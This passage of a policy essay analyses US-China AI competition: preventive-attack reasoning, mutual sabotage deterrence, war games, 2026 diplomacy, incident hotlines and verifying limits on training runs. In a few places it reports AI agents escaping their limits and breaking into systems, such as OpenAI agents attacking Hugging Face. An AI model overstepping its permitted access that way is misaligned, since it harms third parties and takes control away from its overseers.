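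Each government would also have poor intelligence about its rival. Even with Anthropic's help, METR was very unsure how much of the company's acceleration came from AI, and a Chinese spy would usually see less than METR did. American officials can't test the models that Chinese laboratories keep private. Stealing a model's weights would help, though even its developers keep discovering what a model can do for months after training it.

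Officials may not understand their own country's AI much better. In *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview published by the research organisation RAND, its vice-president Jim Mitre said that the American government was not well prepared for AGI. A president in a crisis would rely on people in both technology and national security, but Mitre thought that people in technology were a little out of their depth on national security, and that many people in national security didn't know where the technology might be going.

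Leaders would act on what they believed about AI, which might be wrong. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. Fearon may be right that AI can't reliably disarm a nuclear power, but that won't prevent a war if the power's leaders don't believe it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that officials think the first country with AGI might be able to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal. An official who believes that about a rival's project will find it very hard to wait for proof.

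### Why a declining state might attack

War is wasteful, so two governments that know roughly who would win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. In a 1995 article on the causes of war, Fearon gave the standard explanation of why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his reasons is that a rising state can't credibly promise to be generous once it is strong.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 15 in a war, whoever wins. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 20 per cent chance in five years. Fighting now is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to it. If it waits, it can expect a settlement worth about 20, because it will be weaker by then. The rising state would gladly promise it 50 for good, since keeping the other 50 is better than the 40 − 15 = 25 it could expect from a war now. Both would be better off with this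 deal, but the declining state knows that in five years the rising state will have no reason to keep its promise, so it attacks.

This is a preventive war, because the rising state isn't about to attack anyone. Its intentions today hardly matter, because a sincere promise from its present government wouldn't bind the next one, or even the same one after it became more powerful.

The United States once considered a preventive attack on China for similar reasons. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be an enormous danger. In July 1963 he had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China's weapons programme, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department analyst argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much less than others feared. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked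 attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The analyst's view has held up well, but Kennedy's fear was sincere, and a different president might have acted on it.

An attack on AI projects would be a bigger gamble than the numerical example suggests, because the attacker couldn't be sure that the rival's AI would bring dominance or that an attack would prevent it. A rough condition for attacking is:

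chance of being dominated × chance that an attack prevents it × loss from being dominated > expected cost of attacking

Suppose a government puts the loss from a rival's domination at 100, the chance that an attack would work at 30 per cent, and the expected harm from attacking, including retaliation, at 12. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival's AI project will lead to domination, the expected benefit of attacking is 3, which is less than the harm, so it stays at peace. If an alarming intelligence report raises that estimate to 80 per cent, the expected benefit rises to 24 and the government attacks, even though the rival's AI may not have changed.

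### When an attack is most likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework for these pressures at RAND and applied it to three scenarios. They examine the political effects of AGI without predicting whether anyone will build it. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but they think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

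The risk of a preventive attack depends most on what leaders believe about AGI. As quoted in the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country's advantages to last. The risk is lower if a government expects AI to spread slowly or thinks it can catch up, because it then loses little by waiting.

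According to the general theory, an attack is also more tempting if it takes few resources, is likely to work or is easy to deny, and less tempting if the rival can retaliate or rebuild quickly. A government that can steal the rival's model has less reason to bomb the data center where it runs.

Burdette and Demelash argue that a country with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than a country trying to prevent one, even though it is already winning. It would know that AGI works, while its rival would have to act on a forecast. Its AI might also give it better weapons and better ways to hack the rival's data centres. The United States was in a similar position when it had a nuclear monopoly after 1945, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, despite the temptation. Still, if they are right, Americans who worry that China would attack out of desperation should be at least as worried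 that their own government would attack if it got AGI first.

The beliefs that make an attack most likely closely resemble the strong versions of premises 1 and 2 of the restriction argument. Import AI points out that if powerful AI is coming, officials need to know, but telling them may make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant seems a poor solution, because they would then learn about it during a crisis. It would be better to teach them how uncertain the claims about lasting dominance are.

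### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller divides ways to avert a preventive attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed by hardening data centres, hiding them, or building enough spare capacity to recover. Punishment means threatening retaliation. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or letting the rival see what a project is for.

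Protecting data centres can conflict with reassuring a rival. A government that hides its data centres makes them harder to destroy, but its rival then knows even less and may assume the worst. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is harmless, but they can also report where its cooling system is, which would make it easier to attack.

Punishment is the most familiar approach but probably the least reliable here, because the victim has to know who attacked it. If a hacker quietly corrupts a training run, the victim might wonder whether its own engineers made a mistake. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which former officials and others faced a Chinese disinformation campaign that escalated to physical attacks on American AI infrastructure. The players struggled to establish who was responsible quickly enough to respond.

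AI agents that get out of control make this even harder. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had instead broken into Alibaba's data centres during a tense month, Chinese officials could easily have mistaken the accident for American sabotage. It might have taken OpenAI days to learn enough to correct them.

Denial has fewer drawbacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims only to avoid disaster during the race, not to win or slow it. In a later RAND podcast, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller blames part of the danger on the idea that one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing some threshold. The United States can start on resilience without knowing whether he is right, a considerable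 advantage over strategies that depend on a forecast.

### Fear of ambiguity and fear of speed

Governments might also try to get through the dangerous period sooner, though experts disagree about whether this would help. In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which each state is unsure of its rival's capabilities and intentions. She says a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and AGI might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the danger is speed, and says competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising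 its nuclear deterrent.

If the chance of war were 0.2 per cent each month, the total risk over five years would be about 11 per cent. Cutting the period to one year would reduce that to about 2 per cent if the monthly risk stayed the same. But if rushing raised the monthly risk to 1 per cent, the total would be back to about 11 per cent. Kreps is right if speed shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the monthly risk.

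Brundage's argument seems stronger so far. Kreps wants a race that is both fast and open, but competition gives companies and governments reasons to hide what they have, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Reaching AGI sooner also wouldn't necessarily end the ambiguity, since the rival would still have to guess what the AGI could do and how many copies were running. But Kreps identifies a real drawback of slowing down, since slow progress alone doesn't make a long period of mutual suspicion safe.

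### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both helped persuade Washington that it was in an AI race with China.

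Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert operations to degrade a training run and, if those fail, physically damage the data centres. Each government knows this, so none makes such a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would have good reason to sabotage a rival's project, because a rival that controlled superintelligence could overwhelm them and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody. They combine this deterrence with limits on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to stay competitive.

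This idea deserves more attention than its name suggests. It doesn't require the two sides to trust each other, and each would keep its right to defend itself. The threat of covert sabotage is also fairly credible while most AI companies have weak security. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, and sabotaging a training run could be even less visible.

The theory of AI deterrence depends on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from IAPS, a Washington think tank that studies AI policy, lists this among the theory's premises. IAPS also notes that the theory, like RAND's model of racing, treats each country as one decision-maker, which doesn't fit the United States well. A Chinese threat might therefore persuade the president but not the head of OpenAI, and Beijing would have to hope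 that the president could make the company stop.

The most detailed criticism comes from RAND. Mazarr repeats several objections from an earlier commentary he wrote with two colleagues, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons or have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might also gamble on reaching superintelligence before its rival struck, and then use it to block the attack.

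The objection that there are hundreds of targets applies less to sabotage than to bombing, since hackers might need to ruin only one important training run. Repeated sabotage would be harder, because the victim would look for the intruders and improve its security. The lack of an agreed threshold is a more serious problem, because deterrence works best when each side knows what it mustn't do. If Washington can't tell which training run would provoke Beijing, it may provoke Beijing by accident or conclude that the threat is a bluff.

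Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and each could retaliate after any attack. Under MAIM, each side plans to strike first and watches the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while improving their intelligence gathering, keeping up in AI, and above all making their societies more resilient. He admits that the promises would be easy to break, but resilience would still be useful if either country broke them.

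His plan also depends on his forecast that progress will be gradual enough for leaders on both sides to see that no single moment brings absolute dominance. If AI research accelerates sharply, they will lose that reassurance. METR's findings at Anthropic are not nearly enough to show that this will happen, but they make it harder to be sure that progress will be gradual.

Game theory hasn't resolved the dispute. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of its basic model, and that conditions for cooperation can appear only after the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.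 As in the payoff tables for racing, the answer depends on how bad each government thinks losing would be compared with a shared disaster. Mathematics can't settle that judgment, and leaders may not know how they would weigh the two outcomes until a crisis.

### What people do in war games

War games let researchers watch people make such choices, although the players know the stakes aren't real. RAND designed a game called Breakwater to explore when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents initial observations and hypotheses from the early plays. A few games can reveal possibilities that planners had missed, but they can't show how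 often real governments would choose them.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. Their advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage recommended more aggressive action. This fits Burdette and Demelash's framework, though people who already favour aggressive action may also be more inclined to hold such beliefs.

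In Intelligence Rising, an older game about AI, teams play governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers have become more worried about this over time. In their experience, disrupting chip supplies tends to slow AI without stopping it, and makes the situation less stable. This is uncomfortable for supporters of restriction, who propose similar measures.

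War games probably exaggerate the appeal of force. A session lasts only hours, so players want something to happen, and most have never had to tell a president that a strike might kill thousands. Americans playing Chinese leaders may also rely on American assumptions about China. But real officials can be more reckless than players when their own careers or survival are at stake. The games are better evidence that intelligent people can talk themselves into an attack than that they usually would.

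### The shocks of 2026

Governments faced a small example of the problem in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview suddenly gave Anthropic a hacking tool that no known Chinese model could match. The American bank JPMorganChase wrote that such models could widen differences in capability "overnight" and put civilian systems, from power grids to hospitals, on the front line of conflict between states. It also expected China to develop comparable technology.

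Limits on access, such as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, sharpened the difference between the two countries. These limits are sensible because they keep a dangerous tool away from hostile hackers, but they also keep it away from engineers in a Chinese hospital who want to repair the hospital's software before someone attacks it. Beijing could see a policy meant to prevent misuse as an attempt to leave China exposed to attack.

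The White House didn't slow AI development in response to the year's advances. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* reports that Trump still refused to hold AI back in late September, after OpenAI had paused training and Amodei had asked for a slower pace. Trump did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies that month on internal controls and outside auditors. His administration also agreed to a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, and then in November restricted Chinese access to American chips abroad.

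Beijing's public response was also fairly calm. It dismissed Amodei's proposals as Cold War thinking and promised countermeasures after the November rule. Chinese scholars kept arguing for talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, wrote that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but that AI creates risks that no country can manage alone. The centre doesn't speak for the government, though universities in Beijing rarely publish foreign-policy advice that officials would dislike.

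Neither government behaved in public as if it thought a decisive threshold was near. Trump was willing to sell China H200 chips, and Xi turned most of them away. Both choices, especially Xi's, would have been very strange if the two leaders had believed that the other country's AI would soon threaten their own country's survival. Mazarr likewise finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest, in which adoption matters as much as having the best model.

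This calm is only weak evidence of how they would react to a larger shock. Mythos was dangerous mainly in hacking, where Chinese models were only months behind, so Beijing could expect to catch up soon. A system that also designed weapons and sped up its own development would be much more frightening, particularly if Chinese laboratories were two years behind. Public calm also doesn't rule out secret activity. If either country sabotaged the other's training runs in 2026, both would have had reasons to keep quiet.

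In less than twelve months, Washington called AI a race, sold chips to China, agreed to talk about accidents and then tightened its restrictions. This showed that governments can pursue several policies at once without settling what they believe. In a crisis, Beijing would have to interpret such mixed signals, and it might pay attention only to the threatening ones.

### Taking over the laboratories

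A government that believed a threshold was near might take control of its own laboratories before it acted against its rival's. Mitre, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), asks what the American government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers on demand. It seems very unlikely that any president would leave such a system entirely to its owners. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

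The government could take over a company without buying or seizing it. It could put officials in the company's offices, require security clearances, decide who may use its models, or become so large a customer that the company can't refuse it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was a mild example of such pressure, and Anthropic's first victory in court showed that a company could resist.

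American history suggests that the legal limits depend on how serious the emergency seems. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, using wartime powers that Congress had given him, and the government ran them until 1920. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Two months could be a very long time if AI were developing quickly. Moving secret work from a laboratory to a government site would also be much harder to reverse than seizing a steel mill.

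China's Communist Party could easily order several laboratories to merge and share their chips and researchers. Running the combined laboratory well would be harder, because the engineers might resent their new managers, and a single large project would lose the variety that competing companies provide.

A government takeover of American AI laboratories could make AI safer. It would let the laboratories stop racing one another, could improve their security, and would give Beijing somebody to negotiate with. But it would weaken the checks that are supposed to make American control of AI less dangerous than Chinese control, because the president would command both the armed forces and the best AI.

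The Chinese government would also be watching for signs that the threshold was near. Mitre warns that an American Manhattan Project for AGI might spur China to race. Soldiers guarding an American data centre would be a much clearer sign than a test score, but China could misread it. The American government might have sent them because an AI system had escaped its limits, while Chinese intelligence concluded that the final push for dominance had begun. IAPS thinks Chinese sabotage would lead the American government to become more involved in AI, so each side's precautions could convince the other that the threshold was close.

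### A rival with nothing to lose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also show why it would be so dangerous. If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, a state losing the race has a strong reason to attack. The same reasoning applies to restriction, which is meant to leave China further behind. The better it works, the more Chinese leaders may fear what the United States will do with its lead.

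Suppose Beijing is the government in the earlier example. It puts the loss from American domination at 100, the chance that an attack would work at 30 per cent and what it would lose by attacking at 12, so it will attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40 per cent. With Chinese laboratories six months behind, it might put that chance at 20 per cent. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of only 6, which is less than 12. If restrictions leave the laboratories two years behind and still losing ground, Beijing might raise its estimate to 60 per cent, and an attack would prevent an expected loss of 18.

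Supporters of restriction can reply that the same lead makes an American attack less likely, because a US government sure of staying ahead would have no reason to bomb Chinese data centres. They can add that China has so far responded to chip controls by building its own industry, which is expensive but peaceful. Both replies have some force, particularly while Chinese leaders don't expect AI to bring anyone lasting dominance.

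But restriction probably only delays China, so the American lead would eventually start to shrink. If the United States had AGI by then, it would hold a monopoly it was about to lose, which Burdette and Demelash consider the most dangerous position. Officials who had argued for years that Chinese AGI would be intolerable might find it hard to accept once export controls could no longer prevent it, and sabotage would be the next option.

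The United States could reduce the danger by protecting its data centres. In the example, cutting the chance that an attack would succeed from 30 to 10 per cent would reduce the value of attacking from 18 to 6, even with China two years behind. Washington could also try to make losing the race less frightening for China by promising to share AI's benefits and accept limits on how it would use its own systems. But Beijing would have to trust that promise knowing that the United States would soon be strong enough to break it.

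## What agreement with China could achieve

If the US and China could prevent much of the feared harm by agreement, premise 6 would be hard to defend, because an agreement would be far less damaging than a trade war over chips. Since 2024, the two governments have promised to talk about AI, warn each other about accidents and keep people in charge of some military decisions, but neither has promised to slow down AI development.

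### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks began in Geneva the following May and went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

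The two presidents still reached a small agreement in Peru that November. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes it as a shared position that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. That is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, since software could still sort radar data or advise a president as long as a person decides. It was also easy to accept, because neither leader wanted to give that decision to a machine and the agreement required no inspections.

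Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but they weren't particularly interested. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments, and officials began exploring an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Washington think tank CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance.

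In September, the two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, as United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. It helps that both men can speak for their presidents. But because the trade talks also cover tariffs and coal, either side can offer or withhold cooperation on one issue, including AI safety, to get something on another.

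Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit later that month. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House describing a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry gave a similar description but kept the term "AI".

Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow AI down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, which is not an offer to slow it down.

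### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent suggested a more ambitious dialogue in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri made a similar proposal in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. His article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would go well beyond a hotline because it concerns preventing accidents as well as communicating after them.

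Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge to cooperate more on AI but no major breakthrough. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks.

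Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. He added that AI shouldn't authorise major military operations by itself. If both governments mean it, this covers much more than the 2024 nuclear statement. But neither has put it in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to software.

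Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In Shenzhen he had just declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain between two presidents, though he may not have decided what he wants.

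The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before Shenzhen that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and the presidents have announced little since then that suggests otherwise.

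### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical proposal. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

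Some Chinese commentators ask for more than this. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should also settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one of them doesn't comply. These demands are sensible, and their detail is some evidence against the view that the Chinese government considers runaway AI an academic subject.

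The account also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks California could go first while Washington hesitates. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. That is soon enough to learn from an accident but far too late to respond to a crisis. A developer may also be slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI was when it took a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

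The other side also has to believe a warning, and a government that had deliberately attacked its rival's power grid could use the channel to call the attack an accident. The other side might also not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

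These problems are good reasons to practise using the channel, but it is still worth building. It costs almost nothing and might prevent a war that neither side wanted. But it only deals with accidents and misunderstandings. It wouldn't stop Beijing from using advanced AI to dominate its neighbours if it chose to, so the channel can't replace restriction, though it could make restriction less dangerous.

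### What a stronger agreement would have to check

To replace restriction, an agreement would have to limit what each country builds, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, think ordinary arms control agreements suit AI badly. Their paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) argues that the difficulty of controlling a technology with both civilian and military uses depends on how easily outsiders can tell those uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into an economy and its armed forces. AI's uses are hard to tell apart, and the technology is deeply built into both. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and a drone programme on the same day. Inspectors who looked closely enough to find the drone programme would also see much that the data centre's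 owner had good reasons to hide.

The physical parts of AI are easier to check. Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. An H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts, including cooling. A site that size is difficult to hide completely, although a legitimate data centre could draw as much power.

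Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If China declared a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them elsewhere, a check of 100 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But this check wouldn't detect chips that were never declared, whether someone smuggled them in or a Chinese factory made them secretly.

Undeclared factory output may be the bigger problem. If inspectors could estimate Chinese production only to within 5 per cent, a count of a million chips could be wrong by 50,000. Those 50,000 chips would be enough for the banned training run even if they were somewhat slower than the H200. An agreement is therefore much easier to check while China buys its chips from a few foreign factories whose output others can count. To the extent that chip controls have pushed China to make its own, they have made a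 later agreement harder to verify. Controls on chipmaking machines make it easier, because they limit the number of factories inspectors would have to watch.

Once inspectors had found the chips, they would need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training, while the developer keeps a log of the data and methods used. Inspectors could then detect a false account of the training by rerunning small parts of it and checking whether they got the same weights. But both countries would have to trust the equipment that saved the records, and China is unlikely to trust an American chip that reports to inspectors.

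The threshold would also go out of date. If better methods each year halved the computing power needed to train a given model, then after three years a permitted run could produce a model that had once needed eight times the limit. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time inspectors would have to enter more data centres belonging to more companies.

How a model is used after training is even harder to check. Anyone can copy a finished model onto a few drives and give it to an army. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is especially hard to verify, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approves its targets, and its owner can change the software overnight. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even an honest government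 might gradually stop keeping the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure.

Under an agreement, inspectors could probably verify limits on very large training runs, given several years of preparation. They couldn't verify that Beijing had stopped using AI for surveillance, or that either country's army had stopped putting it in drones. Supporters of restriction are worried about misuse, which inspectors would find hardest to detect.

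### Agreements that need less trust

Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is an "AI cartel", in which the United States and China, the main suppliers of advanced AI, would agree to limit what they sell. They could keep the most dangerous capabilities away from everyone else without first limiting each other. Nuclear export controls are a good precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union worked with other suppliers on common rules for nuclear exports, even though each kept thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

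A cartel against releasing downloadable models would be easier to police than a limit on research, since anyone can see when a company publishes a model. It would also address both governments' fear of terrorists with biological weapons. But China would have to give up more, because the best American models are already closed, while Chinese laboratories win users around the world by letting them download theirs. Beijing would lose some of that advantage, so Washington would have to offer something in return, possibly chips.

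The idea also conflicts with what Chinese officials say they want. In October, the foreign minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A ministry spokesman had told reporters in September that the United Nations should have the central role, Xinhua reported. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a say. Some of this may be aimed at governments in poorer countries, which would resent being shut out by the two richest suppliers. China has spent years presenting itself as their champion, so joining a cartel against them would damage its diplomatic standing.

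A cartel would not limit the Chinese government's own use of AI, so for supporters of restriction it could only supplement restrictions on China's AI.

Under a strategy known as "contain and verify", the United States would use controls to hold back China's AI while it prepared ways to check compliance with an agreement. It would then use the controls as leverage to get that agreement. This addresses a weakness of restriction alone, which only delays China's progress.

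Iran shows how trading sanctions relief for limits on a technology can work and how it can fail. Years of sanctions helped bring Tehran to a deal in 2015, under which it shipped out most of its enriched uranium and let in inspectors. The inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying, but in 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and restored the sanctions. A Chinese negotiator would remember this. Beijing would be giving up training runs it could never get back, while the next president could restore any chip controls that Washington had relaxed. If Congress writes those controls into law, as it is trying to do, the current president may not be able to relax them at all.

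RAND's "Rideout" strategy of making the United States more resilient avoids that problem because it needs no agreement. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer from Chinese hackers, from criminals and from an American AI agent that has escaped its limits. This resilience doesn't weaken China, so Beijing has little reason to object.

Resilience also makes agreements easier. A government can accept less thorough inspections if cheating would give its rival only a modest advantage than if it would let the rival shut down the country. Resilience is much less useful against threats it can't absorb, such as a superintelligence that no one can control any longer, and it does nothing for people in Xinjiang. But it is a direct alternative to restriction for addressing the fear of Chinese attacks on the United States, and it can go wrong in fewer ways.

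### Whether a lead helps negotiation

Many supporters of restriction also want an agreement, but only after the United States has secured a lead. They think China is more likely to accept limits if it has lost hope of winning. Anthropic expects a wide American lead to give Washington more leverage over Beijing on AI governance. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, takes a similar approach. He asks AI companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate on slowing down, and he hopes governments will cooperate, but he would deny China advanced chips in the meantime.

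In a simple model, a larger American lead improves America's terms but creates no more room for agreement. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the added danger of an unrestrained race is as bad for each country as losing 15. If the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 45 to it and 25 to China, so both would gain from any deal that gave China between 25 and 55 of the prize. If restriction raises the American chance to 80 per cent, racing is worth 65 to the United States and 5 to China, and the acceptable deals give China between 5 and 35. China has to accept less, but the range is still 30 wide.

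Disagreement about the size of the lead can leave no room for a deal. If Washington puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent while Beijing thinks the race is even, the United States will want at least 65 per cent of what is at stake and China at least 35, which leaves nothing to bargain over. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, seems to have this in mind when he says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. A lead too large to deny might solve the problem, and so might better measurement. Trump claims a lead of one to two years, while most experts put it at about half a year. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent suggested, could bring the two governments' estimates closer together.

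Washington also has to be willing to make a deal, and a lead may not make it more willing. Trump gave America's lead as his reason for not opening up, while Chan thinks confidence in the lead gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. Both seem true, since Trump approved the talks but refused to concede anything in them. An American government with a two-year lead might be even more open to talks and even less willing to make concessions.

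Jeffrey Ding holds that tighter controls undermine cooperation, and the Geneva talks support his view. The Americans wanted to discuss the risk of losing control of AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss US export controls. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still describes the controls as "economic coercion" contrary to the two countries' common understandings, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. If Sullivan is right about the trap, each new control makes the next safety proposal look more like another control.

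The Shenzhen meeting is harder for Ding to explain. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips on 16 November, and two days later Xi went to the airport to embrace Trump, which he had never done for a visiting leader. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks China was trying to stop a spiral of further controls. If so, the threat of new restrictions gave Washington some leverage. But Washington got a warm welcome and a vague pledge to cooperate, not a limit on Chinese AI, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures the same week.

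An earlier threat of sanctions produced a firmer agreement. In 2015, while the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, Xi agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets through cyberattacks. Security companies saw such attacks fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The Los Angeles Times lists those negotiations among several that Washington later decided had put American companies at a disadvantage. The newspaper suggests that Beijing could again win concessions by pleading that it is behind, in which case an obvious American lead would strengthen China's bargaining position.

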